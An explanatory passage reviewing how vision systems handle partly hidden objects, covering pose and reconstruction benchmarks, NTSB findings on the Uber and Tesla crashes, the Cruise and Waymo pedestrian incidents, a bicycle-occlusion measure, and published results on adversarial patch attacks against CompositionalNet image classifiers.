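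The model was the most accurate of those compared at L0 and L1, with 79.5% of its estimates within 30 degrees at L1. At L3 it was 7.6 points behind OrientAnything V2, which was trained on many computer-generated images with known poses and used larger input images. OrientAnything V2's training data also overlapped with the test, which may matter a great deal. Adding the overlapping dataset to the training data of its predecessor, OrientAnything V1, raised accuracy by 7.4 points at L0 and by 16.5 points at L3, from 48.0% to 64.5%.

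In a test with a single black box, the cube-based model's accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the box grew to cover 40% of the object's bounding box. It then fell faster, to 70.8% at 50% coverage, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. These scores are not comparable with NeMo's, because the newer test allows for objects that look the same from several directions.

*Reconstruction by Generation* (Zadaianchuk, Barcellona and colleagues, April 2026) introduced RecGen, which relies much more on scale. RecGen generates an object's complete 3D shape, surface appearance and pose from one or two pictures with depth measurements. Earlier methods often cut the object out of the picture before reconstructing it, and could then mistake the visible part for the whole object. RecGen also receives the surrounding picture and a mask showing which pixels belong to the object, so it can use the occluder as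 a clue that part of the object is hidden.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared RecGen with SAM3D, another recent reconstruction system, by measuring the distance between the predicted and true surfaces as a share of the object's size. With at most 3% of the object hidden, the average error was 4.4% for RecGen and 5.3% for SAM3D. With 40–70% hidden, it rose to 7.3% for RecGen and 11.6% for SAM3D. The researchers attribute RecGen's ability to complete hidden shapes to its training on occluded scenes, but they did not test a version trained without such scenes.

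RecGen started from a pretrained model with about 1.2 billion parameters. It was then trained on 3.2 million computer-generated pictures for two days, using 64 high-end processors. The test objects were mostly household items, and each came with a depth image and a mask of its visible part. In traffic, a separate system would first have to find the partly hidden vehicle and mark its visible pixels.

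## Can occlusion cause road accidents or be exploited on purpose?

In 2019 Kortylewski and colleagues gave two fatal accidents as examples of vision systems failing in unfamiliar situations. They attributed the first, a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, to a driver-assistance system that classified a truck in an unusual pose as sky. They attributed the second, the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona, to a failure to recognise a person partly hidden by a bicycle. The official investigations did not find that occlusion caused either crash.

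### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's recordings that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

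| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
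| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how objects with its label usually move. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. "Bicycle" was a reasonable label for a person pushing one, but the system predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

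The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. By then, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Within Uber's braking limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was about 50 metres away when the label first changed to "bicycle", so a correct prediction and immediate braking at that point could still have prevented the collision.

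The human operator was looking down while a television programme streamed on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been attentive. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

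The investigation does not support the idea that the bicycle hid the woman. She was walking east with the bicycle on her left, and the car came from the south, so she was between the car and the bicycle and, if anything, hid part of the bicycle. The NTSB attributed the missing pedestrian label to Uber's design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The combined outline of a person and a bicycle may have made the labels less stable, but the NTSB did not report this. Kortylewski and colleagues probably relied on earlier accounts, since the NTSB's final report was not available when they wrote their paper.

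### The Tesla crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S, which hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph. The Tesla's driver, who died, was using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but needs the driver's supervision. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. A witness reported that nothing blocked their view and that sun glare was not a problem.

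The car did not brake or give a warning, and its data contained no sign that it had detected the truck. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. The car's automatic braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could also respond to an object it couldn't classify, but only if the camera and the radar both detected it. None of the companies that US regulators asked had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

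The NTSB's report doesn't confirm that the system mistook the truck for sky. The images recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event, and the recorded data included no label for the truck. Kortylewski and colleagues presented this crash as a failure on an unusual view rather than on a hidden object, so it isn't evidence about occlusion. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

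### Two crashes in which people were hidden

A later crash is better evidence that a driving system can fail to recognise a partly hidden person. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, part of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over to the kerb.

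Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian* quotes the technical report's finding that the pedestrian was "substantially occluded" from the lidar just before impact. Her feet and lower legs were still visible in a side camera. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of stopping where it was.

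Recognising the woman from her legs might have prevented the dragging, though not the first collision with the human-driven car. The failure also involved the taxi's response after a collision. Cruise's recall notice, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covered this response, including after a collision with a person low on the ground in front of the taxi.

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who came out from behind a vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her, and her injuries were minor. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and slowed to below 6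 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). If so, braking removed almost nine tenths of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

On that account, detection was delayed because other vehicles hid the child, not because the system failed to recognise a child it could partly see. No classifier can recognise someone who is completely hidden, so a car can only slow down in case someone is there. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

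These few crashes can't show how often driving systems miss partly hidden people. A car that fails to recognise a half-hidden cyclist usually passes without hitting anyone, so no agency investigates.

### What a driving system has that an image classifier lacks

The classifiers in the vehicle tests had to identify an object from one photograph, whereas Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and received new measurements many times during the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so they can detect an obstacle that the system can't identify.

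Repeated observations should reduce a classifier's errors, but by less than if its errors in different video frames were independent. With independent errors, a classifier that missed a partly hidden cyclist in 40% of frames would miss the cyclist in five frames running only about 1% of the time. But if a parked van hides the same half of the cyclist in all five frames, a classifier that fails on the first will probably fail on the rest. Video helps most when the car or the cyclist moves enough to reveal new parts.

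The benefit of several sensors depends on how the system combines them. If a camera misses an obstacle 20% of the time and a radar independently misses it 10% of the time, a system that brakes only when both detect the obstacle will fail to brake in 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of cases. A system that brakes when either detects it will fail in only 2%, but it will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. Tesla's rule for unclassified objects required the sensors to agree.

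Sensors on the same car also share almost the same viewpoint, so a van that blocks a camera's view of a cyclist will usually block the lidar's too. The detector tested on the nuScenes driving scenes combined cameras with lidar and still did much worse on mostly hidden vehicles.

Single-image tests therefore predict crash rates poorly, but they measure a weakness that can affect the rest of the system. As a cyclist passes behind parked cars, different parts come into view and the classifier may change its label. In Uber's 2018 system, each change would have erased the cyclist's previous positions. Uber later changed its software to keep these positions when the label changes, which should make the system less sensitive to labelling errors.

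### Measuring how much of a bicycle is hidden

Detectors are hard to compare on partly hidden cyclists because datasets define occlusion differently. Mangubat and Gilroy (2025), in *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model*, list three examples. One dataset's "heavy" category covers 40–80% occlusion, another's corresponds to 50%, and a third has only easy, moderate and hard examples. People assign these levels by judgement, so a detector's scores on "heavily occluded" cyclists may not be comparable across datasets.

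Mangubat and Gilroy propose using the visible parts of a bicycle to calculate how much of it is hidden. Their program detects wheels, frames and handlebars and assigns each part a fixed share of a standard bicycle's area.

| Part | Area | Share of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Each wheel | 3,400 cm² | 41% |
| Frame | 1,454 cm² | 17% |
| Handlebar | 110 cm² | 1% |

The hidden share is 100% minus the total for the visible parts. For example, if the program finds one whole wheel and the handlebar, it calculates that 58% of the bicycle is hidden. It also uses the shape of the box around a wheel to judge whether the whole wheel is visible. The method doesn't require an outline of the complete bicycle, which ordinary photographs rarely come with.

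The main difficulty is that the program treats any part it fails to detect as hidden. Trained on two datasets combined, the part detector found only 48% of the labelled parts. If it missed one wheel of a fully visible bicycle, the program would calculate that 41% of the bicycle was hidden. On the smaller dataset alone, the detector found 85%, but Mangubat and Gilroy acknowledge that their data may not represent the variety of real scenes. They demonstrated the calculation on nine example scenarios, with results from 0% to 79.5% hidden, but did not compare these with independently measured areas.

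A wheel seen at an angle also has a narrower box, so the program may count the wheel as partly hidden when nothing is in front of it. The program counts the frame as either fully visible or fully hidden. The two wheels make up 82% of the bicycle's area because they are measured as solid discs, although much of that area is gaps between the spokes.

The proposal would make tests more comparable if everyone used the same program, because its errors would at least be consistent. For a benchmark, it would be safer for people to mark the visible parts and the program to do only the arithmetic. Otherwise, the pictures in which the program misses the most parts will tend to get the highest occlusion levels, even when little is hidden. The measure also covers only the bicycle, and Mangubat and Gilroy suggest combining it with a similar measure for the rider.

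### Patches designed to mislead a classifier

Occlusion can also be deliberate. In a mask attack, someone covers part of a picture to make a classifier fail. An adversarial patch is also a kind of partial occlusion, since it is visible to people and covers only part of the picture, but the attacker chooses its pattern and position to mislead the classifier as much as possible.

A CompositionalNet's occluder model should limit the harm from such patches, as it does with ordinary occluders. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robustness Out of the Box* with three networks based on VGG-16: an ordinary VGG-16, one with adversarial training (training on pictures that contain misleading patches), and a CompositionalNet trained without patches.

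Two automated attacks, Texture PatchAttack and Sparse-RS, added patches covering at most 10% of a PASCAL3D+ picture in total. Both are black-box attacks, which use a network's answers but not its internal weights. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct answer.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Texture, one patch | Texture, four patches | Sparse-RS, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
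| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

The CompositionalNet was much more robust in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under the Sparse-RS attack, it still classified about 81% of all pictures correctly, compared with 24% for the adversarially trained network and less than 1% for the ordinary one. Cosgrove and colleagues trained the adversarial network on weaker attacks than those in the test, because they considered that training on the stronger ones would take too much computation to be practical. Adversarial training might therefore do better than this result suggests.

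The texture attack still succeeded against the CompositionalNet 49.2% of the time with eight patches, and 71.8% of the time when patches could cover half of the picture. The CompositionalNet's occlusion maps often showed where the patches were, even in some cases where the attack succeeded. Cosgrove and colleagues suggest that a system could output "uncertain" when the map shows a lot of occlusion, then rely on other sensors or act more cautiously. The maps also mark some ordinary background as occluded, so such a system would sometimes be unnecessarily cautious.

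### Weaker results on traffic signs

Cosgrove and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pictures of German traffic signs, with patches covering at most 1% of each picture. The CompositionalNet recognised 61.7% of the unaltered signs, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, which the CompositionalNet's kernels did not distinguish well.

To improve this, the researchers fine-tuned the backbone so that single local features could predict the class. They replaced the usual head with a simple classifier *W* applied at each position and took the most confident prediction:

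P(*y* | *F*) = maxₚ softmax(*W* *f*ₚ)_y

This made the features distinguish a "30" from a "70". After the researchers rebuilt the CompositionalNet on the new features, its accuracy rose to 75.9%, but the texture attack's success rate also rose, from 23.7% to 40.6%.

They then used the improved CompositionalNet as a backup for an ordinary CNN, as in the 2019 system, with a confidence threshold of 0.99 or 0.95. The last column below is the share of all signs that each network still classified correctly under the Sparse-RS attack, calculated from the published accuracy and success rates.

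| Network | Accuracy without attack | Texture attack succeeds | Sparse-RS succeeds | Still correct under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 7% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 95.5% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 20% |
| Original CompositionalNet | 61.7% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 35% |
| Combined, threshold 0.99 | 85.1% | 36.4% | 66.0% | 29% |
| Combined, threshold 0.95 | 93.0% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 23% |

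The version with a threshold of 0.95 nearly matched VGG-16 on unaltered signs. Under Sparse-RS, it was only about three points better than adversarial training, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 pictures. Its lead was clearer under the texture attack. A patch that makes the CNN confidently wrong also bypasses the backup.

### Attackers who know the defence

Cosgrove and colleagues did not test white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network and can use its weights to design a patch. A black-box attack can still adapt to a defence by using the network's outputs, and Sparse-RS did so for each picture. The texture attack may have adapted less, because the researchers describe preparing separate textures for each dataset but not for each network. The 18.0% success rate of Sparse-RS on vehicles is therefore a better guide to the CompositionalNet's weakness than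 the 7.8% for a single textured patch.

An attacker with full access could look for patterns that the occluder model doesn't flag. The design doesn't rule this out, because the occluder model offers no protection at positions where the features fit the wrong class well.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of how a defence works, easily broke most existing defences. Those defences altered the picture before classifying it. The result shows that a defence can look strong until it faces such an attack, but not that CompositionalNets would fail too, because they work differently.

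Chiang and colleagues responded with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer for a given picture. Cosgrove and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only patches smaller than 1% of the picture. CompositionalNets resisted much larger patches in the black-box tests, but without a guarantee.
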